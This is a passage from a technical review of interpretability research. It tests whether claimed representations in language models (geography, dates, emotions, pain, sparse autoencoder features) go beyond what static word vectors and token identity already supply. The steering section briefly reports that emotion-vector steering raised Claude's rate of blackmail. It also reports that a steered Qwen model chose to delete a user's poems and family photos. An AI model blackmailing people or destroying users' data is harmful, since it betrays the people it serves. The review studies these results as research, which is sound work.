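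Word vectors account for only part of this finer ordering. When Barenholtz also removed the remaining structure that word vectors could predict, the correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39. Removing an equal amount of variance at random left them at 0.54 and 0.52. This is some of the study's best evidence that Llama's hidden states contain geography that averaged word vectors lack. It still doesn't establish a map, because the correlations within a country might only reflect which province each place is in, just as correlations across the world might only reflect which country it is in.

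Gurnee and Tegmark's dataset of places in the United States would be a useful next test because it covers a single country. Probes on this dataset reached an R-squared of 0.80 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and 0.86 for the largest, so a probe trained on one country can do far better than one might expect from Barenholtz's within-country correlations. Barenholtz didn't test word vectors on this dataset, and doing so would require a separate oracle based on states. The Llama probes did much worse on places within New York City, with an R-squared between 0.22 and 0.36.

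### Centuries

An oracle given the century of each person's death has an R-squared that rounds to 1.00. Barenholtz infers that the language models' gains come from putting people in the right century. That is true, but almost inevitable, because the dates span nearly 2,800 years and guessing the middle of the right century is off by at most about 50.

Llama's median error is 95 years, compared with 175 for GloVe, so even Llama often places people in the wrong century. On a timeline this long, the right century is most of what one could ask for, so the distinction between coarse sorting and fine ordering is less informative for dates than for places. No representation orders people well within a century, and Llama's correlation there is 0.12.

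### Knowing which Washington

Some of Llama's lead over averaged word vectors may come from information about which person or place a name refers to. The next table therefore adds Barenholtz's entity vectors from Wikipedia2Vec and covers only names that have an entity vector.

| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, km | R², year of death | Median error, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
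| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

The first two rows use the same text and training method, so the gain of 0.13 to 0.18 comes from having a vector for the right entity rather than for the words in its name. For year of death, the entity vectors beat Pythia-2.8B and are statistically indistinguishable from Llama-2-7B. That is strong evidence that fixed associations can support a timeline about as accurate as the one Gurnee and Tegmark's method finds in Llama-2-7B.

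The result for places is less clear than R-squared alone suggests. Barenholtz reports that the entity vectors match Pythia-2.8B, and their R-squared values are about the same, but Pythia's median error is less than half as large. Llama's typical error is smaller still. R-squared is calculated from squared errors, so a few predictions on the wrong side of the world can outweigh many good ones. Pythia apparently makes more of these huge mistakes than the entity vectors do.

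The comparison may also favour the entity vectors. Each vector is already assigned to one place or person, whereas Llama has to identify which one a name refers to. The vectors were also trained on Wikipedia, including the links between its articles, and Gurnee and Tegmark drew their places from Wikipedia-based data. A town's article may well link to its neighbours and its province. Llama, however, was trained on far more text. Barenholtz presents the entity vectors as proof that fixed associations can perform this well, and does not present the comparison with a language model as a fair contest.

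### Leaving out whole regions and periods

A probe can't use country features to locate a country if its training data contains no places from that country. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore left out one country at a time. They measured proximity error, which for each place is the share of all places whose predicted positions are closer to its true location than its own predicted position is. Zero is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

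For Llama-2-7B, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.170 when the country was missing from the probe's training data. The probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction from the others but in the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model has learned spatial features and that the probe memorises how to convert them into degrees. They acknowledged that features for larger regions could produce the same result.

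Barenholtz's stricter version leaves out a whole continent at a time. Every representation then did worse than always guessing the average coordinates of the omitted continent.

| Representation | R², latitude / longitude, continents left out | R², year of death, periods left out |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | −0.52 / −0.89 | −0.11 |
| Word2Vec | −0.40 / −0.94 | −0.16 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vectors | −0.03 / −0.68 | −0.27 |
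| Pythia-2.8B | −0.31 / −0.74 | 0.11 |
| Llama-2-7B | −0.22 / −0.64 | 0.19 |

Some of these failures are unsurprising. Without the Americas, the probe's training data includes almost no places that far west, and Llama's median error there is 152 degrees of longitude, nearly halfway round the world. But Africa lies mostly within the range of coordinates covered by the other continents, and Llama's predictions for it are still off by about 20 degrees of latitude and 17 of longitude. With a random split, the median errors are 3 degrees of latitude and 8 of longitude.

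If Llama had a single direction for latitude that worked everywhere, a probe trained on four continents should find it and do reasonably well on the fifth. The results count against such a direction, but they don't rule out a map in some other form. If places lie along waves, as Karkada and colleagues' theory predicts, a probe can combine those waves into a straight line over the regions it was trained on and still make large errors elsewhere.

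Entity vectors match Llama on periods included in the probe's training data, but Llama has a clear advantage on periods left out. Llama and Pythia are the only models in the table with positive scores on those periods. In Gurnee and Tegmark's test, leaving out a century raised Llama-2-7B's proximity error only from 0.129 to 0.133.

The predictions are still rough. When Barenholtz left out everyone who died between 1386 and 1599, Llama's median error was 108 years. That period is 214 years long, so a guess at its middle year would never have been off by more than 107 years.

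### Small models, large models and replies

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* provides an independent check with a much smaller model, Pythia-160m. It used the same world dataset and averaged the hidden states over all tokens in a name. The trained model's final layers scored clearly higher than the randomised ones, which scored about 0.38, and the paper concludes that the model encodes space beyond what is in the embeddings. But the embeddings alone scored about 0.45, so this conclusion also requires the trained layers to score higher than the embeddings.

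In Barenholtz's larger models, the layers add much more. Averaged input embeddings have almost the same R-squared for the two coordinates in Pythia-2.8B (0.52 and 0.60) as in Llama-2-7B (0.53 and 0.60). The hidden states, however, improve from 0.76 and 0.79 in Pythia to 0.88 for both coordinates in Llama. Llama's better map therefore comes from its layers rather than from better token embeddings. Llama is larger and was trained on about seven times as much text, so its advantage may come from either.

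Godey and colleagues found that R-squared rises steadily with model size in many model families, and that even tiny models produce a recognisable map. To check whether larger models scored higher only because their hidden states contain more numbers, they joined each hidden state to a copy of itself, which made the scores slightly worse. Probes were also somewhat more accurate for countries whose names occur more often in a sample of the training text, but the population of a place made no difference. These results fit the idea that the map depends on what people write about, although any map learned from text would presumably be better where there is more text.

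Barenholtz tested no model larger than Llama-2-7B and notes that bigger models may hold more than coarse sorting. Gurnee and Tegmark's results partly answer whether they do. From 7 to 70 billion parameters, R-squared rose from 0.88 to 0.91 for places in familiar countries and from 0.79 to 0.84 for year of death. But the proximity error for missing countries barely improved, from 0.170 to 0.164.

Gurnee and Tegmark don't seem to have published a reply to Barenholtz. Barenholtz criticizes only their probes, but they also found individual neurons in Llama-2 that track place or date, and they intervened on some of them to see how the model's output changed. Static vectors can't reproduce that evidence.

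Other researchers still cite the original finding without a baseline. *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as showing that language models store latitude, longitude and time internally. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) is more cautious about what correct answers show, and separates recall of places seen in training from generalisation to regions outside the training data. Nobody seems to have compared static vectors with Llama-2-70B on the same names, or with a current model.

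## Are emotion and pain already present in the words?

In *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for emotions inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. Hollowell, who replicated part of the study, describes the method. Claude wrote 12 short stories for every combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics, 205,200 in all. For each emotion, the researchers averaged Claude's hidden states over its stories, subtracted the average over all 171 emotions and removed the components associated with neutral text, which left a single vector.

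The arrangement of these vectors resembled a standard psychological map of human emotions. Their first principal component tracked valence, or how pleasant an emotion is. The second tracked arousal, which separates activated states such as rage from calm ones such as serenity. Across 45 emotions with human ratings, the components correlated with those ratings at 0.81 for valence and 0.66 for arousal. Sofroniew and colleagues concluded that the vectors encode "the broad concept of a particular emotion".

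### Stories that never name the emotion

The prompt told Claude never to use the emotion's name or a direct synonym, so that the vectors would reflect emotions and not just emotion words. But the ban still allows most words associated with an emotion. Barenholtz points to the study's example for "desperate", a man facing arrest who has lost his job and been left by his wife. Words such as "arrest" often occur near "desperate" in ordinary text, so a probe can detect desperation from them even when the banned word is absent.

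*AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) offers a stricter set of texts, with 192 short scenes that contain no emotion words, each paired with a neutral version that keeps the characters, objects and setting. In one scene a man finds that his brother has emptied his daughter's college fund, and in the neutral version the fund has grown by four percent. Even so, a sentiment scorer that mostly looks words up in a list rated the emotional scenes as more negative than the neutral ones. Keeman's test statistic works out to an AUC of about 0.69. The strongly positive or negative words the scorer found included "death" and "died", but no emotion words.

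Keeman treats these words as part of the situation rather than as leakage. That is fair if the question is whether emotion words have slipped in, but a probe can still use them. In an earlier study of 96 such scenes, *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) found that probes on six language models told emotional scenes from neutral ones with an AUC of 1.000. Keeman concludes that this falsifies the "keyword-spotting hypothesis". The study's lexical check used a list of 20 to 25 words for each of six emotions, plus some generally positive and negative words. That can rule out the detection of emotion words, but it doesn't test whether averaged embeddings would separate the same scenes. The probes reached their ceiling in early layers, as one would expect if much of the difference were already in the embeddings.

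### The same stories without the network

Hollowell repeated the Claude analysis on the base version of Gemma-2-27B, an open model. The base version has not been further trained as an assistant. The original stories aren't public, so Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a new set of the same size. In a hand-checked sample of 300 stories, 298 clearly portrayed the intended emotion and none named it.

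The baseline uses the same stories but never runs the network:

1. Split the 205,200 stories and 500 neutral dialogues into tokens, and look up Gemma's input embedding for each token.
2. Average the embeddings in each text from the 50th token onwards.
3. Average the results over each emotion's stories, and subtract the average over all 171 emotions.
4. Find the main components of the neutral dialogues' embeddings, and remove them from the emotion vectors.
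5. Analyse these vectors exactly like the ones from the hidden states at layer 31, Hollowell's main layer.

| Measure | Input embeddings | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| First component and human valence ratings | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Second component and human arousal ratings | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Variance on first / second component | 23.1% / 14.5% | 26.7% / 13.4% |
| Cosine similarity, "afraid" and "scared" | 0.960 | 0.987 |
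| Cosine similarity, "joyful" and "happy" | 0.916 | 0.977 |

The vectors for "afraid" and "scared" are nearly the same before any layer has run because stories written for the two emotions use much the same vocabulary. The similarity doesn't come from the stories containing the words "afraid" and "scared".

Hollowell compared the geometry as a whole by tabulating the cosine similarity of every pair of emotions, once for the embeddings and once for layer 31. The RSA score between the two tables was 0.882. Layers 0 to 11 (Gemma's first transformer layer is layer 0) average 0.887 when compared with layer 31, so by this measure they bring the geometry almost no closer to layer 31's. Layers 12 to 21 average 0.898. Most of the change comes at layers 22 to 26, and from layer 27 to layer 34 the score is 0.999.

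If the score of 0.882 is read as a correlation, the embedding table accounts for about 78% of the variation in the layer 31 table (0.882²), not 88%. The remaining variation could matter a good deal for particular emotions.

Hollowell also sorted the emotions into ten groups and compared the groupings with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. The groups from the embeddings scored 0.481 against those from layer 31. The sorting method starts from random positions, so its results vary even on the same vectors. Two runs on the layer 31 vectors scored 0.686 against each other on average and 0.467 at worst. The embedding groups therefore match the layer 31 groups about as well as the two least similar layer 31 runs match each other.

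### Why arousal is the exception

In Hollowell's comparison, only arousal is nearly absent from the embeddings but strong at layer 31. Every correlation is uncertain because only 45 emotions were rated. Approximate 95% intervals for the embeddings are 0.22 to 0.68 for valence and −0.12 to 0.45 for arousal. Hollowell's intervals for layer 31 are 0.54 to 0.85 for valence and 0.48 to 0.80 for arousal. The embedding and layer 31 intervals overlap for valence but not for arousal.

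The stories, tokens and averaging are the same in both analyses, so the layers must have changed how arousal is laid out. Hollowell concludes that the network "has to build arousal for itself". That goes further than the measurement, which shows only whether the second-largest direction of variation lines up with arousal. The embeddings could hold plenty of information about arousal along other directions. In work Hollowell cites, Hollis and colleagues could recover human ratings of emotional words from static word vectors, though only valence appeared among the leading components. A probe trained to predict arousal from the averaged embeddings would show how much information about arousal they already contain.

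Hollowell also doesn't count arousal as replicated, even though the correlation of 0.67 at layer 31 is almost exactly the figure for Claude. The axis appears only in the later layers and only with the full list of emotions. Before layer 27, arousal's correlation with the second component changes sign, from −0.28 at layer 10 to 0.44 at layer 16 and −0.38 at layer 25. When Hollowell refitted the components on random sets of 27 emotions, the median correlation at layer 31 fell to 0.43.

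The choice of stories matters too. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) extracted emotion vectors from two smaller open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, and had each model write a set of stories. The correlation with arousal peaked at 0.17 in one model and 0.21 in the other with Apertus's stories, compared with 0.45 and 0.41 with Gemma's. Since both models' correlations were higher with Gemma's stories, the difference probably lies in the text. Some of the arousal signal that the layers appear to build may therefore depend on which cues the writer included.

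Valence was more robust, with peaks between 0.72 and 0.83 for every combination of model and stories. But in Apertus, the first component had almost no correlation with valence until about halfway through the network. So Hollowell's finding that valence is already visible in the embeddings may not hold for every model, at least when only the first component is tested.

### Sorting emotions with word vectors

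Barenholtz used static vectors from outside the model to test the ban on emotion words. The stories came from an independent replication that gave the same prompt to a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and covered 12 emotions. Nearly 500 of the replication's 1,300 texts were excluded, almost all because they named an emotion despite the ban, which left 709 stories and 98 neutral dialogues.

Barenholtz built a direction for each emotion the same way, but from the stories' word vectors instead of hidden states, and tested whether it could pick out stories about that emotion on topics not used to build it. A second direction for each emotion used no stories. For "grief", for example, it would be the vector of the word "grief" minus the average vector of the other eleven emotion words.

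| Static vectors | AUC, direction from stories | AUC, direction from the emotion word | Correct out of 12, from stories | Correct out of 12, from the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.84 | 0.75 | 42% | 28% |
| Word2Vec | 0.87 | 0.78 | 48% | 33% |
| fastText | 0.88 | 0.80 | 51% | 31% |

Although the stories never use the emotion word, its vector achieves more than half of the story direction's improvement over chance in sorting them. The share is 75% to 80% when measured by AUC and 54% to 62% when measured by accuracy. Random guessing among the twelve emotions would be right 8% of the time.

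Stories written under a ban on emotion words might be unusual, so Barenholtz also used GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments that people have labelled with 27 emotions. The average AUC was between 0.79 and 0.82. It dropped by only about 0.01 when Barenholtz removed every comment whose text contained an emotion label, a synonym or a related form, about a quarter of the total. Emotion words contribute very little to this result, so banning them is a weak control.

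These tests show that averaged word vectors can pass the original study's check, but they don't show how much Claude's layers add. Measuring that would require scoring Claude and the word vectors on the same stories. The Qwen stories also cover only 12 emotions, and some of the 171 in the original list are much harder to tell apart than those 12.

### Where emotion vectors peak in ordinary text

Hollowell ran 47,274 documents through Gemma and found the token at which each of the 171 emotion vectors had its highest value. For 90 of the vectors, that token was a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word such as "the". A vector that only detected emotion words should have its highest value in ordinary text on one of those words.

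Extreme values tend to fall on uninformative tokens even for random directions. When Hollowell put 200 random directions through the same procedure, 66.0% of their peaks were on such tokens, compared with 51.5% for the emotion vectors. The emotion vectors therefore peak on meaningful words more often than chance, but still only about half the time.

The emotion vectors' peaks rarely fall on the emotion's own name. Hollowell took the 20 documents with the highest peaks for each emotion, 3,420 in total. Only 148 contained the emotion word, and the peak fell on it in 9 of those. This is good evidence against the simplest lexical explanation, that each vector detects the word itself. It is harder to rule out that the vectors detect associated vocabulary. The top 20 peaks for each of 16 fear-related vectors total 320, but they fall on only 72 distinct places. Hollowell describes the whole group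 as behaving like "a single racing-heart detector".

For 36 of the emotions, the highest peak was at a digit in a placeholder such as "NAME_1", which had replaced a person's name. Hollowell gives "NAME_1 was overjoyed" as an example of where such peaks occur. Gemma's attention doesn't cover later tokens, so "overjoyed" can't have caused a peak at the digit before it. The digit's own embedding doesn't encode joy either. Earlier text must have contributed, or the placeholder itself may produce unusual hidden states. Hollowell leaves open whether such peaks are artefacts or places where the model gathers information about emotion. In either case, researchers can't assume that the token with the highest peak is the location of the emotion.

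### A direction for pain

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, looked for a representation of pain in 25 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Half of the 200 sentences in their main set describe physical, psychological, social, moral or cognitive pain without needing the word "pain", as in "The knife slices into my finger." The other half are controls for fear, negative emotion, bad events, harmless bodily sensations and neutral content. They add "I feel:" after every sentence. The pain direction is the average hidden state for the pain sentences minus the average for the controls, after a clean-up like the one in the emotion studies.

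The next table shows how well directions built from different representations separate pain from the controls on held-out sentences. The "template" sentences are a second set with a more rigid structure.

| Representation | AUC, natural sentences | AUC, template sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword counts | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| GloVe | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Word2Vec | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| fastText | 0.88 | 0.79 |
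| 25 language models | 0.91 to 1.00 | 0.82 to 0.94 |

The keyword scores come from an independent review of the pain study. The reviewers concluded that the separation wasn't lexical, but Barenholtz's scores for the static vectors show that this was premature. The median language model scored 0.98 on the natural sentences, where chance is 0.50. Keyword counts achieve 47% of that margin over chance, and the static vectors achieve between 73% and 79%.

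Static vectors separated pain sentences from everyday statements with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.88, but the AUC was only 0.66 to 0.71 when the comparison was with sentences about intense positive experiences, which control for arousal. The directions built from template sentences failed on both control sets, with AUCs between 0.44 and 0.60. Tagliabue and colleagues report that all 25 models separated pain from both sets, although Barenholtz found no exact values to compare.

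Word vectors capture valence well, but the pain direction built from them does not separate pain from joy, probably in part because of how it is built. Three of the five control categories are unpleasant, so subtracting them removes much of the unpleasantness from the direction. What remains may partly reflect intensity, which pain and joy share. The language models' directions go through the same subtraction and still separate the two, which is some of the better evidence that the models' layers add something beyond what is in the word vectors.

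Another control uses sentences that describe injuries and state that no pain is felt. Static vectors also placed these sentences well below the ones about pain. An average of word vectors can't apply "no" to "pain", so the other words must differ enough to separate the two sets, and a model can pass this control without understanding the negation.

### How the comparison creates specificity

The first version of the pain study also argued that the direction was specific to pain because its cosine similarity with the fear direction was only 0.12. An invented example shows how the subtraction can produce such a low figure. Suppose pain, fear, negative emotion and bad events each score 1 for distress and 1 on a feature of their own. Harmless sensations score only on a feature of their own, and neutral sentences score 0 on everything.

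- **Pain minus neutral:** distress 1, pain 1. Its cosine similarity with fear minus neutral (distress 1, fear 1) is 0.50.
- **Pain minus the average of the five controls:** distress 0.4, pain 1, and −0.2 for each control's own feature. Its cosine similarity with fear minus neutral is 0.12.

Nothing about pain or fear has changed. The second direction looks more specific because fear is among the things subtracted from it.

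The real results show the same pattern, as Tagliabue and colleagues acknowledge in a later version. When they built every direction against neutral sentences, the similarity between pain and fear rose from 0.12 to 0.58, and between pain and negative emotion from 0.21 to 0.77. When they built every direction against the pooled controls, the similarities were 0.08 and 0.14. Barenholtz found the same pattern in static vectors under all three constructions. However, sadness was more similar to pain in the models (0.38) than in the static vectors (0.10 to 0.19).

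### What word vectors did not reproduce

Tagliabue and colleagues responded to the static-vector results by running their own static-vector test, and got similar scores for separating pain from controls. They argue that this separation is only one property of the pain direction and that word vectors lack the others. For example, the pain directions from natural and template sentences had a cosine similarity of 0.61 in the language models but only 0.14 to 0.30 in the word vectors.

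The researchers' main evidence comes from 420 short conversations in which the user either insults, threatens or manipulates the model or describes their own suffering. They measured the pain direction at the point where the model was about to reply. Harm aimed at the model scored 1.03 standard deviations higher than the user's suffering. With word vectors, the difference ranged from −0.44 to 0.30.

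The two kinds of conversation contain different words, so this gap alone doesn't show that the target matters. In a more convincing follow-up test, the researchers rewrote the insults so that users aimed them at themselves, turning "You're an idiot" into "I'm an idiot". This cut the scores' rise above neutral conversations by about half, and scores fell in 22 to 24 of the 25 models, depending on the type of insult.

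This makes it unlikely that the insulting words alone produce the result. It doesn't show that the models combine the insult with its target, because addressing the model and using hostile words could each add a fixed amount to the score. In another of the paper's tests, kind sentences addressed to the model also scored about 0.3 above neutral conversations. The test also doesn't establish whose pain the direction represents. Tagliabue and colleagues note that it may represent the pain of whoever is about to speak, which in these conversations is always the model.

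A simpler comparison supports the same conclusion. When the pain sentences changed from "I" to "he", "she" or "they", the models' average score fell from 0.84 to −0.07. For word vectors, the score rose in two of the four sets, barely changed in another and fell clearly only in fastText. Averaged static vectors therefore miss something about who is in pain. Sofroniew and colleagues also used graded scenarios with nearly constant wording, and word averages can't easily explain those results either.

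### Steering is a separate question

Both studies also report steering, or adding a vector to the hidden states while the model generates text. Steering Claude with emotion vectors raised its rates of misbehaviour such as blackmail. Tagliabue and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Qwen 2.5 to stop denying that it has inner states, then offered it a choice between a button that deletes a user's poems and family photos and one that does nothing. It chose deletion 75% of the time with the pain vector, 13% with random vectors of the same length and never without steering.

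The baselines in this section do not test these results, because static vectors don't generate text or make choices.

Steering doesn't settle what a vector means, either. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, steered three models along valence and arousal and changed how often they refused requests. They propose that steering does this by acting on individual words, because the tokens that typically begin a refusal lie in a different part of the valence-arousal space from those that begin an agreement. In the pain study, the steered model often named the harmful button whether it was asked which button was better to press or which was worse, so Tagliabue and colleagues don't interpret its choices as a preference for harm.

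They also removed the pain direction, which made no visible difference to the replies of 24 of the 25 models in hostile conversations. But those 24 models had shown no distress in their replies beforehand, so there was little for the removal to change.

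## Do sparse autoencoder features track concepts or tokens?

The emotion and pain studies started with a property and looked for a direction to match it. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, instead breaks hidden states down into thousands of features without using labels, and researchers then try to work out what each feature responds to. An SAE learns whatever features reduce its error in rebuilding hidden states, and much of what it has to rebuild can come from the token. Finding a feature for grief is therefore not necessarily better evidence of a concept than training a probe for grief, even though nobody chose the feature in advance.

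### From hidden state to features

An SAE is a small network that turns one hidden state h into a long list of feature values z, then tries to rebuild h from them:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the space of hidden states, and ĥ adds up these directions, each multiplied by its feature's value, plus a constant b_dec. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

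‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term is the error in rebuilding h. The second penalizes every active feature, so most values end up at 0. Some SAEs instead keep the k largest values and set the rest to 0.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) train SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, where each hidden state is a vector of 2,304 numbers. Their SAEs have 73,728 features, with 80 to 320 active at a time. A standard SAE processes each position separately, so context can affect its features only through what attention has already added to that position's hidden state.

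### How features get labels and scores

There are far too many features to label by hand, so researchers use language models. Korznikov and colleagues do this for 200 features from each SAE:

1. Collect up to 15 texts that activate the feature most strongly.
2. Have GPT-4o-mini write a short description of what they share.
3. Take 100 other texts, 50 that activate the feature at varying strengths and 50 random ones that don't.
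4. Give a second GPT-4o-mini only the description, and have it guess which texts activate the feature.

The automatic interpretability score is the share of correct guesses, so 0.5 is chance. Another method, fuzzing, marks some tokens in each text, and the judging model decides whether the feature, as described, should be active on them. In simulation scoring, the judge predicts the activation at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

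The score measures how well a description predicts a feature's activation, so features with simple triggers tend to score higher. Suppose a feature fires whenever the word "papers" appears and never otherwise, and its description is "the word 'papers'". All 50 activating texts contain the word and none of the others do, so the judge can get a perfect score by searching for it. A high score would be much harder to get for a sarcasm feature, because the description has to capture the pattern and the judge has to recognise sarcasm in new texts.

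### Interpretable features in an untrained network

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether these scores depend on anything the language model has learned, in a paper first titled *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and of four altered versions of each.

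| Version | Token embeddings | Layers | Does a token always get the same vector? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained | Yes |
| Random layers | Trained | Random | Yes |
| Fully randomised | Random | Random | Yes |
| Step 0 | As before training | As before training | Yes |
| Noise control | New random vector at every occurrence | Trained | No |

In the second and third versions, the random weights have the same mean and variance as the trained weights they replace. Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each SAE and used Llama 3.1 70B to label them and score them by fuzzing. The randomised networks' scores were much closer to the trained network's than to the noise control's. This held across model sizes and layers, and when some of the SAEs were trained on ten times as much text.

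One feature from an untrained Pythia-6.9B fires on "papers". Its automatic description mentions academic papers, court documents, research and education. The network has learned nothing about these topics, since its weights are random. But "papers" has its own fixed vector, so all the hidden states at that word share a component, and an SAE can reduce its reconstruction error by using a feature to represent that component. The texts that activate the feature all contain "papers", and many are about research or documents because people often use the word when writing about those subjects. The meaning in the description comes from the texts and from the model that wrote the description.

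The noise control fits this explanation. Its layers are fully trained, but a token no longer has a consistent vector, and the interpretable features largely disappear.

Descriptions can also hide how simple a feature is. Another feature, from a fully randomised network, fires on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but its description is about people or entities that possess or have authority over something. A researcher who read only the description would think the network had an abstract concept of ownership.

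Random layers can preserve the sparse structure that an SAE is trained to find. If a vector x is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz with most of z equal to 0, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The directions change, but the same few entries of z are active. Heap and colleagues also found that small random networks can make their inputs look sparser than they were. They leave open which effect matters more in a transformer.

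### Measuring abstractness

Heap and colleagues suspected that the trained networks' features were more abstract even though the scores were similar. As a rough measure, they calculate how widely a feature's activation is spread over the vocabulary:

entropy = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

Here pₜ is the share of the feature's total activation in its strongest examples that falls on token t. In bits, a feature that fires on one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3.

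Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained networks, but in the randomised ones it was generally lower and didn't rise in the same way. But high entropy alone isn't a sign of abstraction, because the noise control had the highest entropy and its features followed no describable pattern.

Combining entropy with the interpretability score is more informative. In the randomised versions of Pythia-6.9B, features that fired on a wider range of tokens had worse scores. Only the trained network also had features that fired on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions. This is good evidence that training produces features that do more than detect individual tokens. It doesn't show that they depend on context, since a feature that fired on "soup", "broth" and "stew" in any sentence would also have high entropy and a good description. The version with trained embeddings and random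 layers had access to such associations between words and didn't produce these features, but its random layers may have scrambled the associations. Scoring the features of an SAE trained directly on the embeddings would show whether embeddings alone can produce them. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia's embeddings, but used them to measure sparsity.

They conclude that a high average score can't show that SAE features reflect learned computation, but they don't conclude that SAEs learn nothing from trained models.

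Korznikov and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by randomising parts of the SAE but not the language model. In one version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. This SAE scored 0.88 for interpretability, against 0.90 for one trained normally. The small gap is less surprising given that a vector with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have 36% of its squared length in new directions, so the features could still learn a lot. A stricter version fixed the weights that determine when each feature fires, and about 30% of its features still scored above 0.7. Both versions used hidden states from a trained Gemma, which contain token and context information, so this experiment tests the scoring method and can't show how much of the result comes from tokens.

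### Taking the token out of the SAE

Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, trace token features back to the training data. An SAE minimises its average error, and a few tokens and short phrases make up a large part of any text. Some are more than a million times as common as others, so giving them their own features pays off. In a widely used set of SAEs for GPT-2, Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that 35% to 45% of features mainly rebuild common single tokens, and almost 70% rebuild common pairs of tokens. (A feature can do both.)

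Their solution is to supply the token's part of the hidden state separately:

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec + W_lookup(t)

W_lookup is a table with one vector for each vocabulary item, and t is the token at the current position. The encoder that produces z stays the same. To initialize the entry for t, Dooms and Wilhelm run the language model on just two tokens, the marker that opens a text and then t, and record the hidden state at t in the layer they are studying. They set the entry to a fraction of this vector, usually half, and training then adjusts it.

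For example, suppose the hidden state at "bank" is (2, 5) when the word stands alone and (3, 5) in "river bank". An ordinary SAE has to build (3, 5) from features. If the table supplies (2, 5), the features only need to supply (1, 0), which is what "river" contributed.

The table is also a stronger token-identity baseline than layer 0, because the hidden state of a lone token includes everything the layers do to that token without context.

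In layer 8 of GPT-2, the SAEs with a table rebuilt hidden states as accurately as ordinary SAEs while using about 25% fewer active features. Across several layers, they reached the ordinary SAEs' final quality six to ten times faster. In Pythia-1.4B, a larger model, replacing the hidden states at layer 12 with an ordinary SAE's reconstructions raised the model's prediction error by 7.6%, compared with 4.5% for the SAE with a table. These gains show that token identity takes up a substantial part of an ordinary SAE's capacity, even in the middle of the network.

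The features also changed, with fewer than 5% firing strongly on any lone token. This partly follows from the design, because the table already rebuilds a lone token's hidden state and a feature that fired there would add little. In a blind comparison, the researchers rated features for complexity from 1, for single tokens, to 5, for deep meaning. The average rose from 1.7 to 3.0 for one type of SAE, but they scored only 20 features and describe the result as preliminary.

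### Counting single-token features

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, use a much narrower definition and get much lower numbers. They examined 3.9 million features from six models. For each, they took the 20 strongest activations and applied three tests:

- **Gap:** (v₁ − v₂)/v₁ must be at least 0.3, where v₁ and v₂ are the two highest activations.
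- **Purity:** the same word, ignoring capitals, must account for at least 60% of the 20.
- **Whole word:** the token must begin a word, which excludes fragments from the middle.

In GPT-2 Small, 364 of the 294,912 features (0.12%) passed, and 91% of those were in the first layer. Cho and colleagues report 1.48% because they divide the count from all twelve layers by the number of features in one layer.

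The gap test may also exclude many obvious token features. As written, it compares the two highest activations even if both are on the same word. In Heap and colleagues' example, the three strongest activations on "papers" were 5.72, 5.69 and 5.66, and the top two differ by less than 1%. A feature that responds equally to every "papers" would fail the test. The 0.12% is best read as the share of features that meet one unusually strict definition of a token feature, and it doesn't contradict the estimate of 35% to 45%.

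Cho and colleagues also checked the automatic descriptions of these features. Only 64% contained the token itself, so more than a third left out the word that would have explained the feature. For other features, 8% of descriptions contained the token.

Token features are more than a by-product of the SAE. When the researchers identified such features with a separate method and set them to zero, the model's prediction score for the matching token fell significantly in 178 of 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer. With one family of SAEs, however, the token usually returned to near its earlier rank among the model's predictions, so a feature's importance depends partly on how researchers trained the SAE.

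A token feature can respond to the token the model has just read or promote the one it is about to predict. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) separate the two by comparing each feature's weights with the model's input embeddings and with the vectors it uses to score output tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, many features in the earliest layers matched small groups of related input tokens, but almost none did after the first third of the network. Features that matched output tokens were rare in the earliest layers but made up over half of the features in the final layer. The exact shares depend on the thresholds they chose. The decline in input matches doesn't show that later features ignore the input token, because, as in BERT, the token can stay readable without resembling its embedding.

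### Inserting words to test "reasoning" features

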